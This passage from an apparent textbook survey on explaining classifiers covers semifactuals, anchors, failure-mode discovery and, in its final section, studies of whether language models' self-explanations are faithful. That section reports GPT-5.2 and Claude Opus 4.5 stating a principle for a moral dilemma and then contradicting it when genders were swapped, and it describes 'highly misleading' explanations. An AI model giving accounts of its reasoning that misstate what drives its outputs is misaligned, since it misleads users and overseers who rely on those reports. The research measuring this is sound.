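KLEOR is a simple method guided by the nearest case with a different label. It looks for a case with the original label that lies between this guide and the case being explained, and is as close as possible to the guide. The Most Distant Neighbour method (MDN) doesn't use a guide. It looks for a case with the same label that has an extreme value on one feature but is similar to the explained case on the others.

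The comparison used five measures:

- *Distance*: how far the semifactual is from the original input.
- *Plausibility*: how close it is to a real training case.
- *Confusability*: how easily it could be mistaken for a member of the rival class.
- *Robustness*: whether the method gives similar semifactuals for nearly identical inputs.
- *Sparsity*: how few features it changes.

The table shows how the three methods with the best overall results ranked among the eight on each measure, where 1 is best. C2C-VAE uses a generative network to move the input partway towards a counterfactual. Local-Region fits a simple model around the input and picks the nearby case that only just keeps the label.

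| Method | Guided? | Distance | Plausibility | Confusability | Robustness | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDN | No | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| C2C-VAE | Yes | 2 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Local-Region | No | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

Guided and unguided methods alternated in the overall ranking, so Aryal and Keane concluded that using a guide does not determine how good a semifactual is. The choice between selecting real cases, as MDN and KLEOR do, and generating new ones seemed to matter more. The real cases were more plausible. These results may not apply to images, and none of the measures tests whether a person would learn anything from the explanation.

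### Explaining why the label stays the same

A semi-factual explanation such as "Even if you had asked for $65,000, we would still have approved the loan" may leave a borrower wondering why. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, Aryal and Keane (2026) add a reason to such explanations. In their example, Mark has a credit score of 550 and gets a loan of $20,000. He could have borrowed $65,000 but not $70,000, and the explanation adds that this is because his credit score is fair.

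Their method first finds a large change to one key feature that leaves the label the same. It then moves from the original input to the altered one in small steps, and at each step uses SHAP to measure how much each feature contributes to the label. The trend in a feature's contribution is

*T*<sub>j</sub> = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> (d*φ*<sub>j</sub>/d*t*) d*t*

where *φ*<sub>j</sub> is the contribution of feature *j*, and *t* runs from 0 at the original input to 1 at the altered one. For the key feature, the trend must be clearly downward. The feature with the strongest upward trend becomes the "hidden feature" that the explanation gives as the reason. As Mark's loan gets larger, for example, the loan amount counts less and less in favour of approval, and his credit score counts more, although the score itself doesn't change.

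Aryal and Keane found this seesaw pattern in 89% of about 10,000 good semifactuals from older methods. They then asked 15 people to choose the more useful of two explanations in each of 32 loan scenarios. People chose the explanation with the hidden feature 69% of the time when the bank had approved the loan and 80% when it had refused.

These figures measure preference, not understanding. The study didn't include explanations with a wrong hidden feature, so people may just have liked being given a reason. In another test, 15 other people preferred semifactuals the method rated good to ones it rated bad, by 69% to 31% for approvals and 81% to 19% for refusals. But the ones rated good also described larger changes, which may be all that people noticed.

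The added reason is a causal claim, and the method doesn't test it by changing the credit score and rerunning the classifier. Some classifiers have no hidden feature to find. In the digit reader, slant contributes the same amount at every closure, so lowering the closure of the misread 4 would produce no seesaw. The label stays the same after a fall to 0.51 only because the score started so far above 0.

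### Anchors

An anchor is an if-then rule whose condition is nearly always enough to produce the label. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example of a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the anchor is that if a sentence contains both "not" and "bad", the network will almost certainly label it "positive", whatever the other words are.

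Two numbers describe a rule *A* for an input *x*. Its precision is the probability that an input *z* that satisfies the rule gets the same label as *x*, and its coverage is the probability that an input satisfies the rule at all:

precision(*A*) = P(*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) | *z* satisfies *A*)

coverage(*A*) = P(*z* satisfies *A*)

Both depend on where the inputs *z* come from. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues draw them from a set of real cases. For text, they replace words with similar ones. Among rules with a precision of at least 95%, they choose the one with the highest coverage.

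The 100 digits from the place where slanted writing and closed loops go together provide a small example. The digit reader labels the 50 with closed tops "9" and the other 50 "4". To explain the label "9" for a slanted digit with a closed top, there are three possible rules:

| Rule | Digits covered | Labelled "9" | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted | 50 | 40 | 80% | 50% |
| Closed top | 50 | 50 | 100% | 50% |
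| Slanted and closed top | 40 | 40 | 100% | 40% |

The "slanted" rule isn't precise enough. The other two rules are precise enough, and "closed top" covers more digits of the two, so the anchor is "if the top is closed, the label is 9".

Now suppose the collection also contains 10 upright digits with a closure of 0.52, and that anything above 0.5 counts as closed. These digits score −0.12, so the classifier labels them "4". The precision of "closed top" falls to 50 out of 60, or 83%, and the anchor becomes "slanted and closed top". The explanation has changed even though the classifier is the same, so anyone who reads an anchor needs to know which inputs its precision was measured on.

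With many features there are too many rules to try them all, so the search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It keeps the ten most promising rules at each stage and runs the classifier on more samples only when the best rules are hard to tell apart. The search guarantees with high probability that the final rule's precision is at least 95%.

Anchors can reveal surprising behaviour. For a photograph labelled "beagle", the method kept parts of the dog and replaced the rest of the image with other pictures. The network still gave "beagle" a probability above 90% when the dog was underwater or had a human body. An anchor for a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be rearrested included being male and black, which Ribeiro and colleagues took as evidence that using the model for bail decisions would be unfair.

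Most anchors cover only a small part of the input space. For neural networks on three tabular datasets, precision on new cases averaged between 93% and 97%, but coverage averaged 7.6% for predicting income, 1.1% for predicting rearrest and 16.6% for predicting bad loans. Coverage is especially poor near the decision boundary. For one person with a 57% predicted probability of earning over $50,000, the anchor needed nine conditions, including age, race and occupation. Such a long rule is still useful because it shows that the label is fragile.

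Ribeiro and colleagues tested simulatability by asking 26 students to predict a model's output for new cases, with the option of answering "I don't know". After seeing one anchor for the income model, the students attempted 43% of cases and got all of them right. After one explanation from LIME, which gives each feature a weight, they attempted 89% and got 68% of those right. The anchor helped them recognise which cases it didn't cover. After two explanations, the income results were similar, at 87% correct with anchors and 90% with LIME, but for the rearrest model students were right 96% of the time with anchors and 73% with LIME.

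Ranges may also help when they show which values would lead to a different outcome. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested counterfactuals for a system that predicts house prices rather than classes. Some of the 236 participants saw a single altered house, and others saw ranges of values that would have changed the prediction. Only those who saw ranges estimated true prices significantly better than people without explanations. But the difference between the range and single-house groups wasn't significant, and none of the explanations made people better at predicting the system's output.

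### When the classifier declines to answer

Some classifiers reject an input *x*, refusing to label it, when a certainty measure *r*(*x*) is below a threshold *θ*. *Even if* (Artelt and Hammer, 2022) uses semifactuals to explain these rejections.

One way to measure the certainty of a classification is to compare the input with labelled cases that weren't used in training. Suppose a digit classifier gives "9" a probability of 0.55 and "4" a probability of 0.45. The strangeness of the label "9" is the highest probability of any other label minus its own, or 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10. If only about 3% of the comparison cases are at least this strange for their correct labels, the credibility of "9" is about 0.03. The certainty of the whole classification is the highest credibility of any label. Every other label is stranger than "9", so the certainty is also about 0.03. With a threshold of 0.1, the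 classifier would not return a label.

A semifactual for this rejection is an altered input that the classifier would also reject. It should change few features, but change them substantially, without lowering the certainty. The explanation might be "even if the lower loop had been twice as large, the system would still not have labeled this digit". This gives an idea of how far the input is from one the system would classify. The method produces several explanations for each rejection and discourages reuse of the same features in later ones.

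The two senses of "boundary condition" are nearly the same here, because the explanation describes a stable output, and that output is a rejection, which is a warning about reliability. But the rejection depends on the classifier's own probabilities. If the classifier assigns a high probability to the wrong class, it may not reject the input, and there would be no rejection to explain.

Artelt and Hammer tested the method on one wine dataset and three medical datasets, using conventional classifiers rather than deep networks. They added noise to 30% of the features and explained the resulting rejections. For two of the three classifiers, nearly all the semifactuals were valid on every dataset but the smallest. For the third, only 40% and 49% were valid on two of the datasets.

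Artelt and Hammer see it as a success that the explanations included few of the noisy features, because those features had caused the rejections. This is weak evidence, since each explanation changed only about one feature. In the breast cancer data, which has 30 features, three features picked at random would include about 10% of the noisy ones on average, and the measured figure was 8% or 9%.

### After a favourable decision

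Semifactuals may be most useful to people who already have the outcome they want. *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes* (Kenny and Huang, 2023) gives the example "Even if you halve your down-payment, your loan will still be accepted". Its method, S-GEN, looks for changes with high gain, meaning benefit to the user. Someone has to define benefit for each person, since one borrower may want a larger loan and another may want to work fewer hours. S-GEN can also use a causal model of how features affect one another. For example, a person who starts to earn less will also have a higher debt-to-income ratio.

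Kenny and Huang showed 15 people three loan applications that a bank had approved and three that it had refused. Each application came with a semifactual and a counterfactual, and people rated how useful each explanation was from 1 to 5.

| Decision | Semifactual | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Loan approved | 3.60 | 2.33 |
| Loan refused | 2.60 | 4.53 |

The pattern makes sense because a successful applicant has little use for a change that would have led to refusal, while a refused applicant needs to know what would lead to approval. Still, the study was small, and it measured how useful people found the explanations, not whether the explanations improved their decisions. In their 2024 comparison of methods, Aryal and Keane list it among the few user studies of semifactuals, which they say have design flaws.

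### How an "even if" can mislead

Kenny and Keane say one advantage of semifactuals is that they can make a prediction seem incontestable. This is an advantage only if the prediction is right. The semifactual about slant, for example, would make the misread 4's wrong label seem very secure.

A true semifactual can discourage a justified challenge. A person refused a loan because of a clerical error in their debt record may give up after reading "even if you doubled your income, we would still refuse". Artelt and Hammer call it a kind of "evil" use to make people think they can't change a decision and must accept it. They suggest adding a counterfactual that shows what would change the decision. It is unclear how often people drop a justified challenge, because the loan studies asked only which explanations seemed useful.

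A semifactual can also be true but fragile. Methods that search for the largest change tend to produce semifactuals close to the decision boundary, where a small further change can alter the label. With a closure of 0.51 and a slant of 0.4, the digit reader's score is 0.04 and the label is "9". If the slant were 0.3, the score would be −0.01 and the label would be "4". The semifactual "even if the closure had been 0.56" is slightly weaker, but it holds at every slant.

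Robustness matters most when people act on the explanation. Kenny and Huang imagine a borrower who learns that the bank would approve a loan three times as large, then spends six months looking for a larger house and gets another credit card in the meantime. If the new card changes the decision, the explanation has harmed the borrower. S-GEN therefore requires that inputs close to the altered one also keep the same label. In a test that searched for small changes that would flip the label, 87% of its semifactuals kept their label, compared with 54% and 7% for two methods adapted from counterfactual search.

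Such a guarantee is harder to give for images. Changes too small to see can alter the label of an ordinary photograph, so they can presumably also alter the label of a 9 with an open loop. A semifactual about an image is safest when it covers only the visible change that someone has tested.

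## How failure modes are found and described

Stability tests can't find errors, so the search for failure modes starts from inputs with known labels. Suppose the users of an image classifier read that it is "often wrong on blurry night images". Producing that sentence takes four steps:

1. Run the classifier on images with known labels and collect the errors.
2. Find something that many of the errors share and that most of the correctly classified images lack.
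3. Put it into words.
4. Gather new images that fit the words, and check that the classifier does badly on those too.

A slice is a group of inputs that share an attribute, and slice discovery is the search for slices with many errors. Some methods group the errors first and then look for words to describe each group. Others start with the descriptions and count the errors that each one covers.

### Measuring a failure mode

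For a group of inputs *G*, let

gap(*G*) = error rate inside *G* − error rate outside *G*

*G* is a failure mode if the gap exceeds a chosen threshold and *G* contains enough inputs for the measured gap to be reliable. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines an underperforming slice by the same comparison, and required a gap of 10 percentage points for the classifiers trained in the paper. Among the 100 real 4s given to the invented digit reader, the error rate is 100% for the eight with closed tops and 0% for the rest. This is the largest possible gap, but the 100% error rate is based on only eight digits.

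The size of the group matters because a small group can have a high error rate by chance. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10% of photographs completely at random, so that it has no failure modes at all. An analyst tags the photographs and examines 1,000 groups of ten, each defined by a combination of tags such as "dog", "wet" and "sofa". The probability that a particular group contains at least four errors is

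1 − Σ<sub>k=0</sub><sup>3</sup> C(10, *k*) × 0.1<sup>k</sup> × 0.9<sup>10−k</sup> ≈ 0.013

so about 13 of the 1,000 groups will have an error rate of 40% or more. If wet dogs on sofas are among them, "often wrong on wet dogs on sofas" is true of those ten photographs but false as a description of the classifier. In 100 new photographs of wet dogs on sofas, the analyst should expect about 10 errors.

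Larger groups are much safer. In a group of 30, the probability of an error rate of at least 40% is about 1 in 65,000. New images also help, because the analyst then tests one description instead of picking the worst of 1,000.

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) runs this risk in practice. It accepts groups of as few as ten images and counts a group as an error slice if the model performs 20 points below average on it. For one bear classifier, it found 1,086 error slices, each defined by three attributes. With the random classifier above, a group of ten would meet that standard about 7% of the time. Some of the 1,086 slices are therefore probably due to chance, and identifying them would require new images.

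### Turning features into rules

Photographs don't come labelled with features such as "buckle" or "greenery", and paying people to label them is expensive. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2021) uses features from a neural network instead. Its system, Barlow, passes each image through a separate network trained to resist adversarial perturbations, because people can recognise such a network's features more easily. Barlow selects the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the classifier made an error, then fits a decision tree, at most three levels deep, to predict the errors.

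Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "feature 1456 is below 0.36". Barlow keeps a rule if its group has a high error rate and high error coverage, which is the share of all errors that fall in the group. A person still has to work out what feature 1456 represents. Barlow displays the images that activate the feature most, heat maps of where it is active, and copies of the images altered to activate it more strongly. Judging by these, feature 1456 appears to detect the buckle on a purse.

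The classifier mislabelled 30.9% of purses overall and 41.8% of those with little sign of a buckle, a group that contained 64% of the errors. Singla and colleagues report the difference as an increase of 10.9 points, but the overall rate includes that group. Their figures imply an error rate of about 21% for the other purses, nearly 21 points lower than the group's. The rates may differ on new photographs because Singla and colleagues measured them on the classifier's own training images, which far outnumber the validation images.

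Barlow can also group images by the classifier's output instead of the true label. When the output was "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed of dog, the classifier was wrong 20.9% of the time, and 31.8% of the time when the picture also had little sign of a dog collar. This kind of warning is easier to use than one about closed-top 4s, because the user can see both the output and the missing collar.

Crowd workers found most of the features fairly easy to describe. All 14 machine learning practitioners who tried Barlow could describe the feature for at least one of the two classes they examined, and ten could for both. The other four had trouble with features that combined several concepts, such as sky and wires.

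### Clustering the errors, then captioning them

Eyuboglu and colleagues built Domino, a system that automatically finds words to describe failure modes. It has three stages and uses the shared space for images and text that models such as CLIP provide.

The first stage converts every labelled image into a point in that space. The second stage groups the points with a mixture model, a statistical method that treats the data as a blend of overlapping clusters. The model uses each image's position, true label and classifier output, so images tend to be grouped together if they look alike and the classifier gets them wrong in the same way.

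The last stage compares each cluster with a list of thousands of phrases and chooses the phrase *t* that maximises

*z*<sub>t</sub> · (*z*<sub>group</sub> − *z*<sub>class</sub>)

where *z*<sub>t</sub> is the point for the phrase, *z*<sub>group</sub> is the average point of the cluster and *z*<sub>class</sub> is the average point of the most common class in it. The subtraction removes what the cluster has in common with the rest of its class. For a cluster of cars photographed at night, it should leave something like "night" rather than "car".

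Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a known slice on which a real or simulated model did badly. Domino identified the slice in 36% of them, and earlier methods in no more than 23%. For photographs, Domino ranked the slice's name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of slice, and in the top ten in 49% to 57%. These are good results given thousands of candidate phrases, but a developer who reads only the top phrase will be misled more than half the time.

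Clustering may be part of the problem. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023), in *PRIME*, examined how CLIP arranges photographs of faces that people had labelled for 40 attributes. They compared pairs of faces that shared at least five attributes with random pairs, and in 34% of comparisons the similar faces were further apart. A cluster can therefore leave out many images that fit a description and include others that don't, and no phrase will describe such a cluster well. When Rezaei and colleagues ran Domino on photographs of foxes, its descriptions included "a photo of the titanic sinking". They had adjusted Domino to produce about as many groups as their own method, which may not be its best setting.

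### Tagging the images, then counting the errors

PRIME, the method that Rezaei and colleagues propose, reverses the order. A tagging model first lists what it recognises in every image, such as "grass", "snow" or "orange". PRIME then takes one class at a time, discards rare tags, and tries every combination of up to four of the rest. It reports a set of tags *S* as a failure mode if the set meets three conditions:

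- *Size*: at least *s* images of the class have all the tags in *S*.
- *Severity*: accuracy on those images is at least *a* points below the accuracy for the whole class.
- *Minimality*: removing any one tag from *S* gives a group on which accuracy is higher by at least *b* points.

The value of *b* is 10 for sets of two tags, 5 for three and 2.5 for four. The minimality condition keeps irrelevant words out of the description. For example, if the classifier often misclassifies apes on branches, and nearly every branch is on a tree, adding "tree" to "branch" hardly changes the accuracy, so PRIME leaves it out.

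On Living17, a set of 88,400 animal photographs in 17 classes, Rezaei and colleagues set *s* to 30 images and *a* to 30 points. PRIME found 132 failure modes in under five minutes, 96 of them with more than one tag. One was apes tagged as black, hanging and on a branch. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on new photographs of apes with those tags.

| Tags | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| black | 73.2% |
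| hang | 70.1% |
| branch | 69.2% |
| hang, branch | 56.3% |
| hang, black | 56.3% |
| branch, black | 54.7% |
| hang, branch, black | 41.2% |

A method that examined one tag at a time would have found three mild weaknesses and missed the severe one.

Every failure mode had a drop of at least 30 points on the images used to find it, and about 86% still had a drop of at least 25 points on new images. This is strong evidence that most of the descriptions are true of the classifier and not just of one collection of photographs. Where the drop shrank, chance may explain part of its original size. Domino's descriptions did less well in a similar test.

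PRIME depends on accurate tags. On 100 photographs of butterflies, 87% of the tags that the tagging model assigned were correct, and it assigned 82% of the tags it should have. Tags can also be ambiguous. Accuracy on foxes fell from 82% to 35% for images tagged "zoo" and "white", but "white" might describe the fox or something behind it. Rezaei and colleagues therefore report lists of tags and don't ask a language model to turn them into sentences. A sentence such as "often wrong on white foxes in zoos" would claim that the foxes are white, which the tags don't establish. PRIME also looks mainly for things whose presence lowers accuracy, so it is poorly suited to failures caused by something missing, such as the purse without a buckle.

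HiBug2 also tags images first, but GPT chooses the attributes by comparing pairs of images from the dataset and suggesting what might confuse the classifier, including background features and image quality. One group it described was white teddy bears that weren't holding anything, which a classifier confused with polar bears. There is indirect evidence that many of HiBug2's groups are real. Retraining the bear classifier with extra images from the worst groups raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%, while the same number of random images raised it to 81.7%.

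### Asking people to complete the sentence

*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) has people describe the failure modes. Its interface shows images from one class, with correctly classified images on the left and misclassified ones on the right. The user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it." CLIP then scores how well each image matches the user's phrase, and the interface splits the images at a threshold score and reports how well the phrase separates errors from correct outputs. If the separation is poor, the user can try other words.

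Clarify uses the phrase to retrain the classifier. It divides the training images of that class into those that match the phrase, *D*<sub>1</sub>, and those that don't, *D*<sub>2</sub>, and then minimises

max(*L*(*D*<sub>1</sub>), *L*(*D*<sub>2</sub>))

where *L* is the classifier's average loss on a set of images. Training therefore concentrates on whichever half is going worse, and the classifier can't do well by relying on a feature that only one half has. No new images are needed.

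The 26 people in the main study were not experts and took less than three minutes per dataset on average. One dataset, Waterbirds, shows landbirds mostly on land and waterbirds mostly on water, so a classifier can learn to rely on the background. With ordinary training, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 63.4%. Retraining with each person's best phrase raised it to 69.8% on average, but overall accuracy fell from 96.0% to 84.1%. When the task was recognising blond hair, accuracy on the worst group rose from 31.1% to 83.7%, while overall accuracy fell by only about 2 points. These averages slightly overstate what a developer without group labels could achieve, because Lee and colleagues used such labels to choose each person's best phrase by its effect on the worst group.

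An improvement after retraining doesn't prove that the phrase picked out the hard images. The formula treats both halves alike, so a phrase that picked out the easy ones would produce the same retrained classifier.

Lee and colleagues also used Clarify themselves on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and described 31 groups of images on which a standard classifier did badly. For example, the classifier recognised sliding doors inside buildings but missed every sliding door on a car. Retraining raised average accuracy on the 31 groups from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points. They compared this with Bias-to-Text, an automatic method that extracts keywords from captions of misclassified images. Its top keywords often restated the class, such as "goat" for bighorn sheep, and retraining with them slightly lowered accuracy on the groups those keywords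 described.

### How accurate the newer methods are

Since 2025, several methods have used language models to propose failures as well as to describe them. *VISLIX* (2025), for example, has vision-language models write free-form summaries of the errors in a slice. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies object detectors, which locate objects in an image as well as naming them. A language model suggests conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and a vision-language model scores from 0 to 1 how well each object matches the condition. The method keeps a condition only if errors become more frequent as the score rises.

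Zhang and colleagues adopted this test because a group's high error rate may come from noisy grouping or from the vision-language model's hallucinations. A chance cluster of errors could still pass, because the test ranks the objects by score, looks at many short stretches of the ranking and uses the steepest rise it finds.

The benchmark used to test GH-ESD contains 42 failure modes that experts defined and annotators matched to images over 1,500 hours of work. For object detection, GH-ESD achieved a Precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best alternative. Precision@10 is the share of the ten most typical members of a discovered group that belong to the known failure mode. All predictions outside the known failure modes were replaced with correct ones, so a method cannot mistake random errors for a pattern. Accuracy on a real detector's output could well be lower.

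In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) compared methods on image classifiers with known weaknesses. They used Waterbirds and three other datasets: CelebA, where the classifier labels faces as male or female; MetaShift, where cats appear mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors; and MNIST-Sum, where the classifier adds two handwritten digits. The table gives each method's Precision@10 on one type of classifier.

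| Dataset | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| CelebA | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| MetaShift | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.41 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

These scores measure the quality of the groups, not of the words that describe them. They also compare each known weakness only with the discovered group that fits it best, so a method can report many spurious groups without lowering its score. Konforti and colleagues judged the wording from examples. For one group of women whom the classifier labelled male, Bias-to-Text gave the keyword "native" and Domino gave "man", neither of which would help anyone recognise similar errors.

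### Describing a failure and diagnosing its cause

A description such as "often wrong on blurry night images" can be true whatever causes the errors, so each possible cause needs its own evidence. Eyuboglu and colleagues identify three common reasons why a classifier does badly on a slice: such images were rare in training, the classifier relies on something that usually accompanies the label, or the training labels for the slice were often wrong. Chen and colleagues separate errors caused by the data from errors caused by the difficulty of the task, such as low resolution.

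| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Training included few blurry night images | Adding more of them reduces the errors, and adding the same number of other images does not |
| The classifier relies on something absent at night, such as a blue sky | Adding or removing the sky in a photograph changes the label |
| Many blurry night images had the wrong training label | Independent checkers find the mistakes, and correcting them reduces the errors |
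| The images contain too little information | People who see only the image can't label it either |

Eyuboglu and colleagues cite classifiers that detect collapsed lungs partly by the chest drains used to treat them. One description of the failure is that the classifier often misses collapsed lungs when there is no chest drain, and a doctor could act on this at once. The diagnosis is that the classifier relies on the drain, and supporting it would require an intervention test like those used for other causal explanations.

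Error rates alone can't show whether a feature like the buckle is irrelevant to the class or relevant but given too much weight. Singla and colleagues call their analysis correlational and leave that judgment to experts. Chen and colleagues found that the worst groups for four object detectors overlapped by 86% on average, compared with only 31% for three image classifiers. They take high overlap as a sign that the task is hard and low overlap as a sign of problems with the training data. But models trained on similar data may also share its gaps, so high overlap could come from the data too.

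CB-SLICE is designed to diagnose errors as part of the search for them. It works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people can understand, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then compute the label from those predictions alone. An error must therefore come from a wrong concept prediction or from the step that combines the concepts. CB-SLICE changes the concept predictions one at a time to find those that most affect the label, groups the errors by those concepts, and reports the concepts that most define each group.

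In one group of errors, the classifier labelled landbirds as waterbirds. It had wrongly predicted "medium size" for these birds, and 94% of medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds. The water behind them does not fully explain the errors, because the classifier got about 80% of landbirds on water right. In another group, from MNIST-Sum, the classifier recognised both digits as 1s but gave the wrong sum, because it had rarely seen two 1s in training without their usual red colouring. Fixing the bird errors requires better recognition of size, while fixing the sum errors requires more training examples of two 1s without red.

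This is much better evidence than a caption from a separate model, but it is incomplete. CB-SLICE's scores measure how much a concept changes the output or the grouping, not whether correcting the concept would correct the label. The method also requires this special type of classifier and a list of concepts that includes the true cause.

An automated agent can also run experiments to find failure modes. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) describes SAIA, a language-model agent that generates a hypothesis about what a vision model relies on, tests it by generating or editing images, and revises it. Before finishing, SAIA makes new images with and without the suspected attribute and checks whether the model's scores differ as expected. It reported that one detector built for driving relies on crosswalks to recognise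 pedestrians. This suggests that the detector might miss pedestrians away from crosswalks, which would be dangerous, but confirming it would require measuring the error rate on them.

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models in which they had planted a known dependence. When the dependence was strong, a language model acting as judge preferred SAIA's descriptions to those of three simpler methods about 60% of the time, which is a modest advantage. They also built ten models that each depended on two attributes. When a model required both, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach, SAIA identified both in 80% of cases. When either was enough, it identified both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding one. A developer who fixed only the dependence that SAIA found would leave the other in the classifier.

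### Failures outside the labelled data

If all 100 of the 4s in the digit reader's test had been open at the top, the reader would have made no errors. Its formula and weakness would have been the same, but no method that starts from errors could have described the weakness. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs can give a false sense of security for this reason, and recommend also running standard tests on representative, accurately labelled data.

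A failure can also go undescribed even when the data contains examples of it. PRIME ignores tags that appear on too few images, so with its minimum of 30 it misses a failure that affects only 20 photographs. Lowering the minimum would let in more groups that arise by chance. Domino can only describe failures using its list of phrases, and Clarify relies on a user noticing the failure. Identifying errors also requires correctly labelled images. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the work of labelling which examples belong to an error group by choosing which ones a person should check. In tests on classifying toxic text, it needed as few as 2% of these membership labels, but it still searches only the examples it has.

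*FailureAtlas* (2025) makes the same criticism of slice discovery in general and instead actively explores possible inputs, though for models that generate images rather than classify them. For classifiers, HiBug2 predicts new failure modes by replacing a tag in a known one with a similar tag, or by asking GPT for likely combinations. The bear classifier performed 7.6% below its overall level on the groups predicted by replacing tags and 18.4% below it on those GPT suggested. These predictions are useful guesses about where to look, but Chen and colleagues needed labelled images of each group to check them.

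Image generators can supply examples that nobody has photographed, with the label known from the prompt. Rezaei and colleagues used one to make 50 pictures for each of several descriptions, and the classifier did worse on pictures generated from descriptions of failure modes than on those from descriptions of easy groups. However, a generator may draw a blurry night scene badly or draw the wrong animal. The classifier's apparent error could then be a correct label for the picture, so someone has to look at the pictures before counting the errors.

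## Language models explaining their own classifications

When the classifier is a language model, the user can ask it for an explanation. A model that labels a film review "negative" can also write why it chose that label, how the review would have to differ to get another one, or what kinds of review it tends to misclassify. This requires no separate search, caption generator or list of concepts. The explanation is not guaranteed to be accurate, because the model writes it in the same way as any other text, and it learned to write from text that includes many human justifications. However, most explanations imply something about how the model would classify other inputs, so a tester can check them by running the model on those inputs.

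### Predicting the model from its stated reason

If a model writes that it predicted heart disease because of the patient's age, a reader should be better able to guess what it would predict for a younger patient. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used this idea, called simulatability, to test 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models classified short descriptions of people, for example by whether they had heart disease, earned more than $50,000 or were likely to leave their jobs. One of the seven datasets contained moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. For each case, the model chose one of two answers and explained its choice.

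The researchers then picked a second case from the same dataset that closely resembled the first. Outside the moral dilemmas, the two cases differed in at most two features. Five language models acting as predictors guessed how the first model would classify the second case, once without its explanation and once with it. They always saw the first case and its label. The score is the normalised simulatability gain,

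NSG = (*A*<sub>with</sub> − *A*<sub>without</sub>) / (1 − *A*<sub>without</sub>)

where *A* is the share of correct guesses. It gives the fraction of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered. For Qwen 3 32B, the predictors were right 71.2% of the time without explanations and 81.4% with them. That is about 10 points out of a possible 29, or 35.6%.

| Model | Correct without explanation (%) | Correct with explanation (%) | Normalised gain (%) |
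|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 36.5 |

Every model's explanations helped, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. Within the Qwen family, the gain rose steadily with model size, but a small model had the highest score, and the proprietary models showed no clear trend.

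Even if explanations help on average, some can still be badly wrong. In one dilemma, four men would die if the car went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and hit the men. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight on again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

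Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. This happened with 15% of explanations from the smallest Qwen model and between 6% and 9% of those from the larger models. The term is a little strong, since the predictors might have guessed wrong without the explanation too. On the moral dilemmas, though, some explanations clearly did harm. Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30.4% there, meaning the predictors would have done better without its explanations.

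### How much of the gain is self-knowledge

An explanation might be useful and still be an ordinary justification that any competent writer could have produced. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family, which had given the same answer but had no information about how the first model reached its decision.

Explanations from other models worked nearly as well as a model's own. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with another's. The difference ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points across the five families, so other models' explanations delivered roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The remaining advantage is small, but it is evidence of self-knowledge because it appeared in every family, including one whose models don't write out their reasoning before answering.

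Part of the gain may have more to do with the predictors, which expected too many changes of label when they had no explanation. When the first model gave the same answer to both cases, they wrongly expected a different one 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the predictor. Explanations cut this to 12% to 20%. Almost any sensible reason might help here, since it suggests which differences between two cases don't matter. The two strongest predictors made fewer such mistakes to begin with, and explanations raised their accuracy by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

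*Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower test that doesn't need a predictor. The test inserts a random adjective or adverb into the input and records whether the label changes and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. A faithful explanation should mention the word when it changed the label and leave it out otherwise. The paper's measure, phi-CCT, is the correlation between label changes and mentions of the inserted word. If 50 insertions change the label and 50 don't, and the explanations mention 40 of the first group and 10 of the second, the phi-CCT is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

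An earlier version of the test counted only the words that had changed the label, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating its whole input. Doing so earns no credit under the correlation. Among 62 models, the larger ones generally scored higher. Much of the difference between models trained to follow instructions and models that imitated human explanations was due to length, since longer explanations mention more words, whether or not those words mattered.

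### Classify, edit, classify again

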